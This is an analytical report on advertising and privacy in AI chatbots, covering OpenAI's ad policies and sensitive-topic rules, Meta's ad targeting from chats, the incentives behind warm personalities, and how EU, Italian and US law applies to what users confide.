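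OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the help page for users, lists two settings that control what information the ad system can use. "Personalize ads" lets it use past interactions with ads and other signals from the user's activity in ChatGPT. "Past chats and memory" lets it use earlier conversations and saved facts. Turning personalization off removes profile-based advertising but leaves contextual advertising, in which the system chooses ads from the current chat and basic context such as language and general location.

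The US test used past chats from the start. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, August 2026) described a notice in which OpenAI promised to ask users to opt in before personalized ads began. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, whose laws limit such targeting.

OpenAI says it never gives advertisers chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. Advertisers get totals, such as views, clicks and spending, and counts of conversions, which are purchases or other actions that follow an ad. To count conversions, an advertiser can put OpenAI's Pixel on its own site. The Pixel resembles the third-party trackers on chatbot sites, except that it sends data from the advertiser's site to the chatbot company.

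An advertiser can still learn something about a user's conversation from a click, even if OpenAI doesn't share the chat. Advertisers may add tags to the links in their ads, so a lender could write one ad for conversations about used cars and another for conversations about moving house, each with its own tag. When somebody clicks and fills in an application, the lender has their name and a fair idea of what they had been discussing. The lender can't be certain, because context hints only guide how ads are matched to conversations.

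People can also tell an advertiser things directly. In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents. After clicking an ad, a user can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. According to the help page, the advertiser sees the messages users send it through an ad. Someone who has spent an hour confiding in ChatGPT might easily be just as open with the agent, even though the advertiser can now read what they write.

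### How the rules on sensitive topics loosened

The February announcement, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), said that ads were not eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". OpenAI has since changed the rules several times:

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| **March** | OpenAI publishes its first detailed ad policies |
| **April** | Conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice are no longer off limits by default |
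| **July** | The policies list which health and finance advertisers OpenAI may approve |
| **August** | Licensed US legal services may advertise |
| **November** | OpenAI gives more detail about which conversations are too sensitive for ads |

The April change matters most. Under the February wording, a question about high blood pressure would probably have been off limits to advertising because of its subject. Now that depends on whether the conversation reveals a sensitive personal situation. By October the help page had narrowed its promise from "health" to "personal health". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out that, as of August, OpenAI had not corrected the original announcement to match.

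OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, still bar ads from many of the conversations in which people confide. They exclude conversations that involve a sensitive health condition or significant mental distress affecting a specific person. They also exclude conversations about grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability and serious financial hardship, and those showing unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing mention of one of these topics doesn't necessarily make a conversation ineligible for ads.

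OpenAI also restricts who can advertise. It may now approve US advertisers case by case for products such as personal loans, credit cards, health insurance and medical tests. It bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair, dating apps and adult companion apps. In Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, an agency executive said finance clients were "curious with a big dose of caution".

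The invented message about panic attacks and unpaid rent should therefore get no ad if OpenAI's software classifies it correctly. But if the same user asks for cheap dinner ideas a week later, that chat is eligible for ads, and with both settings on, the ad system can use memories and past chats. The help page and the policies explain where ads may appear, but not whether a fact from an ineligible conversation can help choose an ad for an eligible one, so a user who wants to be sure has to turn off "Past chats and memory".

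Outsiders have little evidence on how well the safeguards work. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, tested 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on July 23, 2026 and got ads on about 26% of them. The rate was 28.69% for health care prompts, compared with 2.64% in an earlier test of AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Search Engine Journal cautions that these were shopping-style questions rather than personal health conversations, so the ads didn't necessarily break any rule. The comparison with Google is rough because SE Ranking used different prompts, picked for Google's ad system.

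The same test suggests that the matching was often poor, since about 14% of the ads were no closer to the prompt that produced them than to a randomly chosen prompt. The share ranged from 2.6% for pets to 54.2% for news and politics. A system that matches ads poorly to questions about newspapers might also misclassify whether somebody is lonely, though OpenAI uses separate checks for the two.

### Meta and the other companies

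Meta mainly uses chatbot conversations to choose what people see outside the chat. It announced in October 2025 that, from December 16, it would use people's text and voice exchanges with Meta AI to personalize posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups or ads for boots. This is profile-based advertising, because the chat adds to a record Meta already holds. People could opt out only by avoiding Meta's AI features.

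Meta said it would not use conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership to choose ads. The list closely follows the GDPR's special categories of data, and neither includes finances. Under these terms, Meta should ignore the panic attacks in the invented message but could use the unpaid rent. At launch, the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

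OpenAI's rule keeps ads out of a conversation about serious financial hardship, where an ad would feel most intrusive. Meta's rule instead governs which facts may enter a person's advertising profile. Facts in that profile can affect the ads the person sees days later in another app, and they might not connect those ads with anything they told a chatbot.

In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). It does show ads in AI Mode, so someone who asks both about insomnia may see ads in only one. Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since 2023, when the product was called Bing Chat. In August 2025 Elon Musk said xAI planned to let marketers pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which would put ads much closer to the answer than OpenAI allows.

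Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside a chat and paid product placements in answers. Its post, *Claude is a space to think*, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore causes such as stress or habits, while an ad-funded one has a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for getting people to use its chatbot longer and more often, though the most helpful conversation may be a short one.

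The argument about incentives is sound, but Anthropic had an interest in making it. The company earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it loses less by giving up ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would.

### What warmth could be worth

A simple formula shows how a chatbot's manner might affect ad income:

Revenue = conversations × ads per conversation × price per ad

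Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, shows an ad in a fifth of them and earns an average of 4 cents per ad shown. Its revenue is 1,000 × 0.2 × $0.04 = $8. If a warmer manner brings people back for another 100 conversations of the same kind, revenue rises to $8.80. If users also explain their needs more fully, and better ad matching raises the average price to 5 cents, revenue rises to $11.

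The trial by Fang and colleagues gives some support for the first step, since people spent about 11% more time a day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. The last step resembles OpenAI's pitch to advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says that users explain their goals, "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". But those are mostly practical details, such as a budget or a deadline, which people also give a curt assistant because they need good advice.

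The ban on ads in sensitive conversations, if the company follows it, weakens the link between warmth and revenue. If the 100 extra conversations are all about grief and loneliness, they earn nothing, and the company still pays to run them. If warmth instead leads users to talk about heartache rather than shopping in 100 of the original 1,000 conversations, only 900 can carry ads and revenue falls to $7.20.

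A weaker, indirect link remains because people who feel close to a chatbot may bring it their shopping and travel plans too, and those conversations can carry ads. Memories from personal chats may also improve ad matching. The rules can change, as they did in April, and OpenAI says it expects to allow more categories of ads over time.

Warmth may also matter less right now than other ways to raise revenue. OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising firms to fill unused space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While some space goes unsold, more conversations bring in little extra revenue. OpenAI has also tested showing several advertisers at once, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, and has introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Both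 could increase the number of ads without changing how the chatbot talks. OpenAI has also cut its ad prices, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and its ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than $1 per user per year, although the figure would be higher if it counted only people who see ads. A Go subscriber paying $8 a month brings in $96 a year. At those rates, OpenAI gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them a few more ads.

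Battelle (2026), in *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, cites an OpenAI goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, about 100 times the August rate. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion people a week by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so the number of users could grow only about sevenfold even if everyone on Earth joined. The remaining growth, about 15-fold, would have to come from more conversations per person, more ads or higher prices. Some of it will come from selling ads in countries where they have only just started, but OpenAI would still be under much more pressure to raise all three than it is today.

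### Subscriptions reward attachment too

Removing ads doesn't remove the motive to make a chatbot warm. A companion app that sells subscriptions has a different formula:

Revenue = subscribers × monthly price × months they stay

At $20 a month, a customer who stays for six months instead of five pays another $20. Longer chats bring in no extra money and use more computing power, so the company benefits mainly when people keep subscribing. Attachment could make them want to stay, and so could disclosure. Somebody who has told a companion about a year of their life would have to start again with a new one, and some of the users Chiu and Foote interviewed already worried about losing their conversations.

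An ad-funded assistant that follows OpenAI's policy on sensitive topics earns nothing directly from a conversation about loneliness. In a companion app without ads, no such rule weakens the link between intimacy and revenue, and that conversation may be exactly what the customer is paying for. The companion app could therefore have a stronger commercial reason to encourage intimacy than a general assistant with ads.

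Attachment fell at the warmest setting in Kirk's trial, so a subscription company also has a reason to limit warmth. It also doesn't need to share what users say, because a customer's secrets can help keep them subscribed without leaving the company's servers. Keeping the secrets there is a smaller privacy risk than passing them on, though they remain exposed to breaches and court orders.

### Whether companies have acted on the incentive

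No company is publicly known to have made its chatbot warmer to increase ad revenue. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 came more than nine months before ChatGPT carried ads, so ad revenue is unlikely to explain it. In December 2025, shortly before announcing its ad test, OpenAI let users turn down ChatGPT's warmth. That would be an odd choice if the company were counting on warmth to sell ads.

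Evidence that a company had tuned a chatbot's personality for advertising would mostly be internal, such as an experiment that compared two personalities by ad income or a decision to release the one that kept free users talking longest. Outsiders could send the same messages to free and paid accounts and score the warmth of the replies. Consistently warmer replies from the free version would be suspicious but only a partial sign, because the plans may use different models.

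Ads might make people confide less. An ad below an answer reminds users that the company uses their words commercially, which could raise their estimate of the risk in the privacy calculus. The effect probably depends on how ads are placed and labeled. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, labeled ads or unlabeled ads. People struggled to spot the ads and rated the responses with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy.

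Those results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT, which labels its ads and puts them below the answer. They also concern trust rather than how much people disclose. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ad test had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. It could test whether ads affect disclosure by showing them to a random half of eligible users and comparing how much personal information each half typed.

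Critics of the ads often quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2024 called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the company's later decision to run ads to internal projections that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI replies that ads pay for a service many people couldn't otherwise afford. It also says that ads don't influence answers, advertisers can't see conversations, and it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), a company representative said that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

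Separating the systems is a good answer to the fear that ChatGPT will recommend a mattress because its maker paid. But a company could keep ads entirely out of its answers and still choose a warm personality that brings people back. OpenAI also promises, "We don't optimize for time spent." That rules out the most obvious way to act on the incentive, but a company could still favor a model that people return to more often, and OpenAI doesn't publish the measures it uses to choose between personalities.

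## European data protection law

OpenAI changed its rules on ads and sensitive topics several times in 2026, and Meta could withdraw its promise to ignore health conversations when it chooses ads. The GDPR, which companies can't change, applies to any company that offers its service to people in the EU, even one with no European office. For the most serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

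### One message, four purposes

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. A basis for answering a message doesn't also cover training a model on it or using it to choose ads. Of the six legal bases in Article 6, three matter most for chatbots: the company needs the data to perform its contract with the user, it has a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't outweigh, or the user has consented.

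Article 9 also bans the use of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is one of them.

For the invented message about panic attacks and unpaid rent, a company would most plausibly rely on these justifications:

| What the company does | Job and rent (Article 6) | Panic attacks (Article 9 as well) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers the message** | Contract | Explicit consent |
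| **Remembers it for later chats** | Contract if the user asked it to remember, otherwise legitimate interests or consent | Explicit consent |
| **Trains a model on it** | Legitimate interests, if the user's interests don't outweigh them | Explicit consent |
| **Adds it to an advertising profile** | Consent | Explicit consent |

A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the company's contract with the user covers that processing, but memory is harder to justify. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. ChatGPT still works with its memory turned off, so OpenAI would struggle to show that it had to save "unemployed" without being asked. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national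 regulators, similarly considers that a contract generally doesn't cover using customers' data to improve a service. Companies therefore usually rely on legitimate interests for training.

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company needs an exception even to reply to a user who mentions having panic attacks. The exception for health care covers professionals who have a legal duty of secrecy, so a clinic's chatbot might qualify but a companion app wouldn't. A company that followed the text strictly would have to get explicit consent when people sign up, or interrupt them when they first mention their health. A consent form would be unhelpful to someone in the middle of a panic attack, and it isn't clear how strictly regulators would insist on one for the reply alone.

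### Why confiding isn't consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement. Explicit consent normally also requires an express statement. Typing "I've had panic attacks" shows that the user wants a response, but not that they agree to an advertising profile they may not know exists.

A company could get valid consent by asking users whether it may use health details from their chats to choose ads, and by still providing the chatbot to those who say no. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. A warm reply can't replace the request for consent, because users who feel understood are no better informed about where their text goes. The Italian regulator found that Replika's maker had not given users enough information for informed consent, according to Mondaq's *US-Based AI Developer Fined €5 Million for GDPR Violations*.

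Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". Under the Facebook ruling, people who type something into a website make it public only if they have knowingly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see it. A private chat clearly doesn't meet that test. A shared chat is less certain, but somebody who sends a link to their sister hasn't chosen an unlimited audience, even if a search engine later finds the page. The people who posted medical questions to Meta AI's public feed did press a button, but if they misunderstood what it did, they didn't knowingly choose to make their questions public.

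Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the EU Court of Justice held that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered from outside its platform, for personalized ads. By the same reasoning, a person's public post about panic attacks doesn't entitle a company to use their private chats on the subject for advertising.

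### Illnesses that users only hint at

Article 9 can apply even when a user reveals an illness only indirectly. A 2022 case (C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their private interests. A state commission published the declarations online, and they could include the name of an official's partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

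In the Facebook case, the Court added that it doesn't matter whether the company wants the sensitive information or whether the information is correct. This is broader than the British ICO's guidance, which depends largely on the company's purpose. Both rulings came after the UK had left the EU, so they don't bind British courts. In the EU, a company that inferred depression from the lost job and the unpaid rent would very likely be processing health data, even if it guessed wrong.

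Taken literally, these rulings could cover most of what people type. A question about hotels with step-free access can suggest that the user has a disability, and long conversations contain many such clues. Companies can reasonably object that they can't ask for explicit consent each time. The Court has not clearly distinguished between text from which a company could infer sensitive information and text it has actually used to do so.

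The rent arrears can also gain protection from being mentioned alongside the panic attacks. Under the Facebook ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set. The invented message is a single sentence, so the ban may well cover the arrears while the sentence stays whole. If a memory feature splits it into separate notes, only the note "has panic attacks" keeps the Article 9 protection.

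### Limits on advertising

Meta argued that it could personalize ads on Facebook without users' consent because it had a legitimate interest in doing so. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in 2023, reasoning that users of a social network, even a free one, can't reasonably expect it to use their data this way without their consent. People tell chatbots more private things than they post on Facebook, so a chatbot company would find it at least as hard to win with the same argument.

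In *Schrems v Meta*, the Court held that data minimization, which restricts companies to the data they need for a purpose, bars a platform from targeting ads with everything it has collected, without any limit on time or type of data. A company therefore couldn't lawfully build an advertising profile from every chat since the user signed up. The Court did not set a time limit, so regulators and national courts will have to decide how long companies can use the data for ads. Users can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company then has to stop.

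Contextual ads don't need a long-term profile, but they still use the text of a conversation. If a system uses a message about panic attacks to pick an ad for a meditation app, it has used health data, and its operator probably needs the user's explicit consent.

### Training, deletion and design

The EDPB addressed AI training in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) sums up the main answer, which is that companies can sometimes rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI models. They have to pass a three-step test. A company that wants to train on the rent message would need to:

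1. identify a lawful interest, such as making its chatbot more helpful
2. show that it needs this data, and couldn't do as well with invented conversations or ones from volunteers
3. weigh its interest against the user's, including whether the user would expect strangers' models to learn from the message.

Offering users an easy way to refuse before training starts would help the company with the third step. But the opinion doesn't analyze special category data, so it doesn't show how the company could use the information about panic attacks under Article 9.

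The EDPB also concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether someone attacks it or uses it normally. After Carlini's experiment with GPT-2, a developer can't assume that its model meets this standard. Regulators can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, order it to delete some of the data or, in a serious case, order it to delete the model.

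Under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, a company must delete a user's data if the user withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing it. The right covers personal data wherever the company keeps it, so a request to delete everything about a user's panic attacks should cover the assistant's memory note as well as the chat. Whether the right extends to the trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous, which is hard for outsiders to check.

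Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. By default, a company may process only the personal data it needs for each purpose. Audits of older ChatGPT histories found that the memory feature had saved health details nobody asked it to save, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. Users may have chosen a chatbot with a memory, but that doesn't explain why the company needs to store their diagnoses. A better design might save dinner preferences automatically and ask before saving anything about health.

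### Consent for trackers

Trackers also fall under the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, anyone who stores or reads information on a user's device generally needs the user's consent. Consent is not needed when the storage or access is technically necessary to transmit a message or provide a service the user has expressly requested.

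Researchers who clicked "reject" on chatbot websites found that some trackers kept running. That can be lawful if the service needs those trackers, but a company would struggle to argue this for a customer-support window that the user never opens.

Clicking "accept" on a cookie banner lets a tracker read the device, but sending a page title such as "Panic attacks and overdue rent" to an advertising company is a separate use of health data. Accepting a banner that mentions only "analytics and marketing" can hardly count as explicit consent to that use.

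### Italy's cases against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been one of Europe's most active regulators of chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to suspend the app in Italy, citing risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On April 10, 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The Garante found that, until the suspension, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* notes that this processing included developing Replika's language model. According to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, Luka also had a deficient privacy policy and no age checks, although it said that minors couldn't use the app. The checks it later added were flawed. EDPB's *AI* reports that the Garante ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and left the legal bases for Replika's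 AI system throughout its life cycle to a separate investigation.

The case against OpenAI went further but later failed. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about it. It also alleged that OpenAI had failed to report a March 2023 data breach to the Garante, had no age checks and had not run an earlier information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and appealed.

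On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the Garante's whole decision because the Garante had no authority to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main office in the EU answers to that country's regulator for data processing that affects several countries. The Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish office on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante formally opened proceedings and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

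The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the new office gained recognition, so it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court held that jurisdiction depends on whether a regulator has made its final decision by the time the office is recognized, and that the Garante should have handed over the whole case.

The court considered only this one of OpenAI's ten objections, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's data. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the ruling, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch. A company could release a chatbot across Europe, open an office in one country afterward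 and take every unfinished case there.

A change of regulator can add years to a case, though the new regulator can still impose a fine. By March 2026, more than three years after people started confiding in ChatGPT, no other European authority had published a final decision on its launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

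In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other digital laws. It isn't law yet. National governments agreed on their joint position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They can't negotiate a final text until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

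The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. A record might no longer count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person, even if another company could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, strongly opposed the change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that the definition determines whether the GDPR applies.

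The governments kept the old definition but added a rule on pseudonymized data, meaning data with names and other direct identifiers replaced. Such data would not be personal for an outside recipient who can't tell whom it describes. A chatbot company might replace the names in its chats with codes and sell the chats to another developer, which could then treat the rent message as outside the GDPR if it had no way to identify the writer. That seems reasonable for a single sentence, but less so for months of chats that mention a hospital job, a divorce and a hometown, because those details together could identify the writer.

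The Commission proposed a new Article 88c on AI training. Its main clause, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), would let companies rely on legitimate interests for the "development and operation of an AI system". Governments rejected the article in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October it had returned as Article 88bis.

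Supporters of the Digital Omnibus say it would make the law clearer. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the changes as adding certainty where the current rules are hard to apply, without reversing policy. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Irish ministers, who led the governments' talks, said the package would cut costs and help innovation.

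Schrems's organization, noyb, takes the opposite view. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including chats and posts from decades ago. Others think the text changes much less. Cornelißen notes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against the user's, because that test is part of the legal basis. The legal scholars Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers concluded, in an article summarized in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that the Commission's version mostly confirmed existing law. The EDPB considered it unnecessary for the same reason.

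If the test survives, noyb's description is too strong, but noyb is right that the safeguards the governments mention, such as the ordinary right to object, already apply. The Commission's proposal had referred to an unconditional right to object, which would protect users better because a company couldn't refuse an objection. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the regulators wanted that right written into the GDPR's main article on objections.

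A proposed new exception to Article 9 of the GDPR would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, published on ztfr.eu, lists health information as an example, so the exception would affect what a user says about panic attacks more than what they say about rent. In the EU governments' version, the exception covers only data that is there incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

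The exception makes sense for a developer that collects billions of web pages and can't check each one for mentions of illness, but it fits chat logs less well. People often ask chatbots about their health, so a company that trains on chats knows it will get health data, even if it isn't looking for any. How much the exception permits could depend on whether that data counts as "incidental". The EDPB and the Supervisor welcomed the idea but asked for a clearer scope. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to an exception for a single technology.

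The governments also dropped a plan that would have let people refuse tracking once, in their browser. They kept the consent rule for trackers but added exceptions, including one for a website's own anonymous visitor statistics. A tracker that receives the title of a chat along with an identifier wouldn't qualify. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click and then wait four months before asking again.

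On November 19, a year after the proposal, LDH published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), in which a coalition urges lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification.

### What the AI Act says about manner

The GDPR regulates data, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and so could be a more natural place for rules on warmth. Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that falsely promises secrecy, gets a user to reveal their debts and passes that information to a predatory lender, but it clearly doesn't cover one that just says "That sounds really hard."

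The article also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again if this distorts their behavior and is likely to cause significant harm. Someone two months behind on rent may well count as economically vulnerable. Loneliness isn't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that isolation is a social situation.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This helps keep users from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but it may not make them more guarded, since many already know they are confiding in a program. Article 50 also doesn't require companies to tell users who can read the conversation.

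The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. They do not cover typed text, but the GDPR still applies to it. *Osservatorio* (2026), an Italian legal journal's index of recent decisions, lists GDPR violations involving an add-on for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams, meant to detect workers' emotions and stress.

### Does the law cover the coaxing?

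Collecting data counts as processing under the GDPR, so the law applies before a company has stored or sold anything. If its chatbot asks a question, the company needs a purpose for the answer. In Zhan's trial, one chatbot responded to questions about changing jobs by asking for people's names and ages. That chatbot would probably break the GDPR's data minimization rule if a company offered it in Europe.

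The law is much less clear when a chatbot is kind but doesn't ask for personal information. A user who mentions panic attacks unprompted has volunteered that information, and the company needed to read it to reply. The GDPR has no rule about tone. The closest is Article 5's requirement that processing be fair, which the EDPB has applied to design. Its 2023 guidelines on deceptive design in social media describe "emotional steering", the use of words or images to make people feel good, safe, anxious or guilty and so influence what they share. A regulator could extend this to a chatbot whose friendliness serves to extract personal details.

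The Luka decision did not test whether a chatbot's warmth affects its compliance with data protection law, although Luka had marketed Replika as a virtual friend that could improve people's emotional well-being. The failings in that case were missing legal bases, poor information for users and a lack of age checks, which would have been just as unlawful in an app with a curt tone.

A regulator who tried would have to show that the company used warmth to get data, or at least that warmth had this effect. The published experiments found small or mixed effects, so they would be weak evidence. A company's own tests could be much stronger evidence, for instance if the company had compared how much users revealed to two personalities and released the one that drew out more. Researchers have no right to see such tests, but the GDPR lets a regulator demand them.

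## Rules in the United States, China and South Korea

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Americans who confide in a chatbot depend on a health privacy law written for hospitals, a consumer protection agency and differing state laws. China has written rules specifically for emotional chatbots, and South Korea's regulator fined a company that had used people's private love messages to build one.

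### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information depends on who holds it. Its privacy rules apply to health insurers, care providers that bill electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. They also apply to "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for these organizations.

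Under HIPAA, a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot must protect what they type, and the AI company that supplies it takes on many of the same duties by contract. HIPAA doesn't apply if a patient types the same sentence into a consumer chatbot, however medical the conversation, because the AI company isn't working for the hospital.

Information can also lose HIPAA's protection when it passes from one organization to another. If patients ask a hospital to send their lab results to an app they have chosen, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but generally not the app's. People who connect their medical records to ChatGPT rely largely on OpenAI's promises about how it will handle those records.

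### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act when a company breaks such a promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

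The closest precedent is the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp promised to keep health information private, then gave users' email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. A companion app that promised secrecy while its trackers sent users' chats to other companies would risk the same charge. The FTC might also treat a chatbot's statement that "your secrets are safe with me" as the company's promise, though this appears to be untested.

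Deception law is much less effective against a company that openly describes what it does. If a company's privacy policy states that it uses chats to help choose ads, the FTC would probably have to argue that the practice is unfair, which is harder to prove than deception.

In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company could break the law by quietly loosening its privacy terms to use people's data for AI. This warning may apply to OpenAI, which narrowed its promise about health conversations after people had connected their records under the earlier one. Applying the new terms to chats from before the change would be riskier for OpenAI than applying them only to later chats.

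The FTC can also require a company to delete trained models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete users' photos and the facial recognition models built with them.

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their companion chatbots. Replika's maker did not receive an order. The orders mainly concern children, but they also cover how the companies make money from chatbots and share data, according to Swift and Miller (2025) in *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pushed for the study after reports that employees had warned companies about weak protections for young users.

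Like demands from European regulators, these orders could uncover companies' internal tests of warmth. The FTC issued them under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it isn't accusing the companies of wrongdoing. No findings appear to be public yet. The agency took almost four years to produce a report from its earlier study of social media and video streaming companies.

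### Health data in Washington, personal data in California

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 31, 2024, protects health data that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to "consumer health data" held by almost any business that serves people in the state, including health information that a company infers from other facts. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary to provide something the person asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorization, valid for one year, to sell it.

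A chatbot company can therefore answer the invented message about panic attacks and unpaid rent without asking for consent. Training a model on what the user said about the panic attacks is much harder to justify, since the user didn't ask for that. Consent under the Act requires a clear affirmative act, and agreeing to general terms of use doesn't count, so a training setting that is on by default looks open to legal challenge. The Act doesn't protect the information about unpaid rent unless the company uses it to infer something about the user's health.

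Washington's attorney general can enforce the Act. Individuals can also sue, but they must show an injury to their "business or property", so someone who is only humiliated when an advertiser learns about their panic attacks may have no case.

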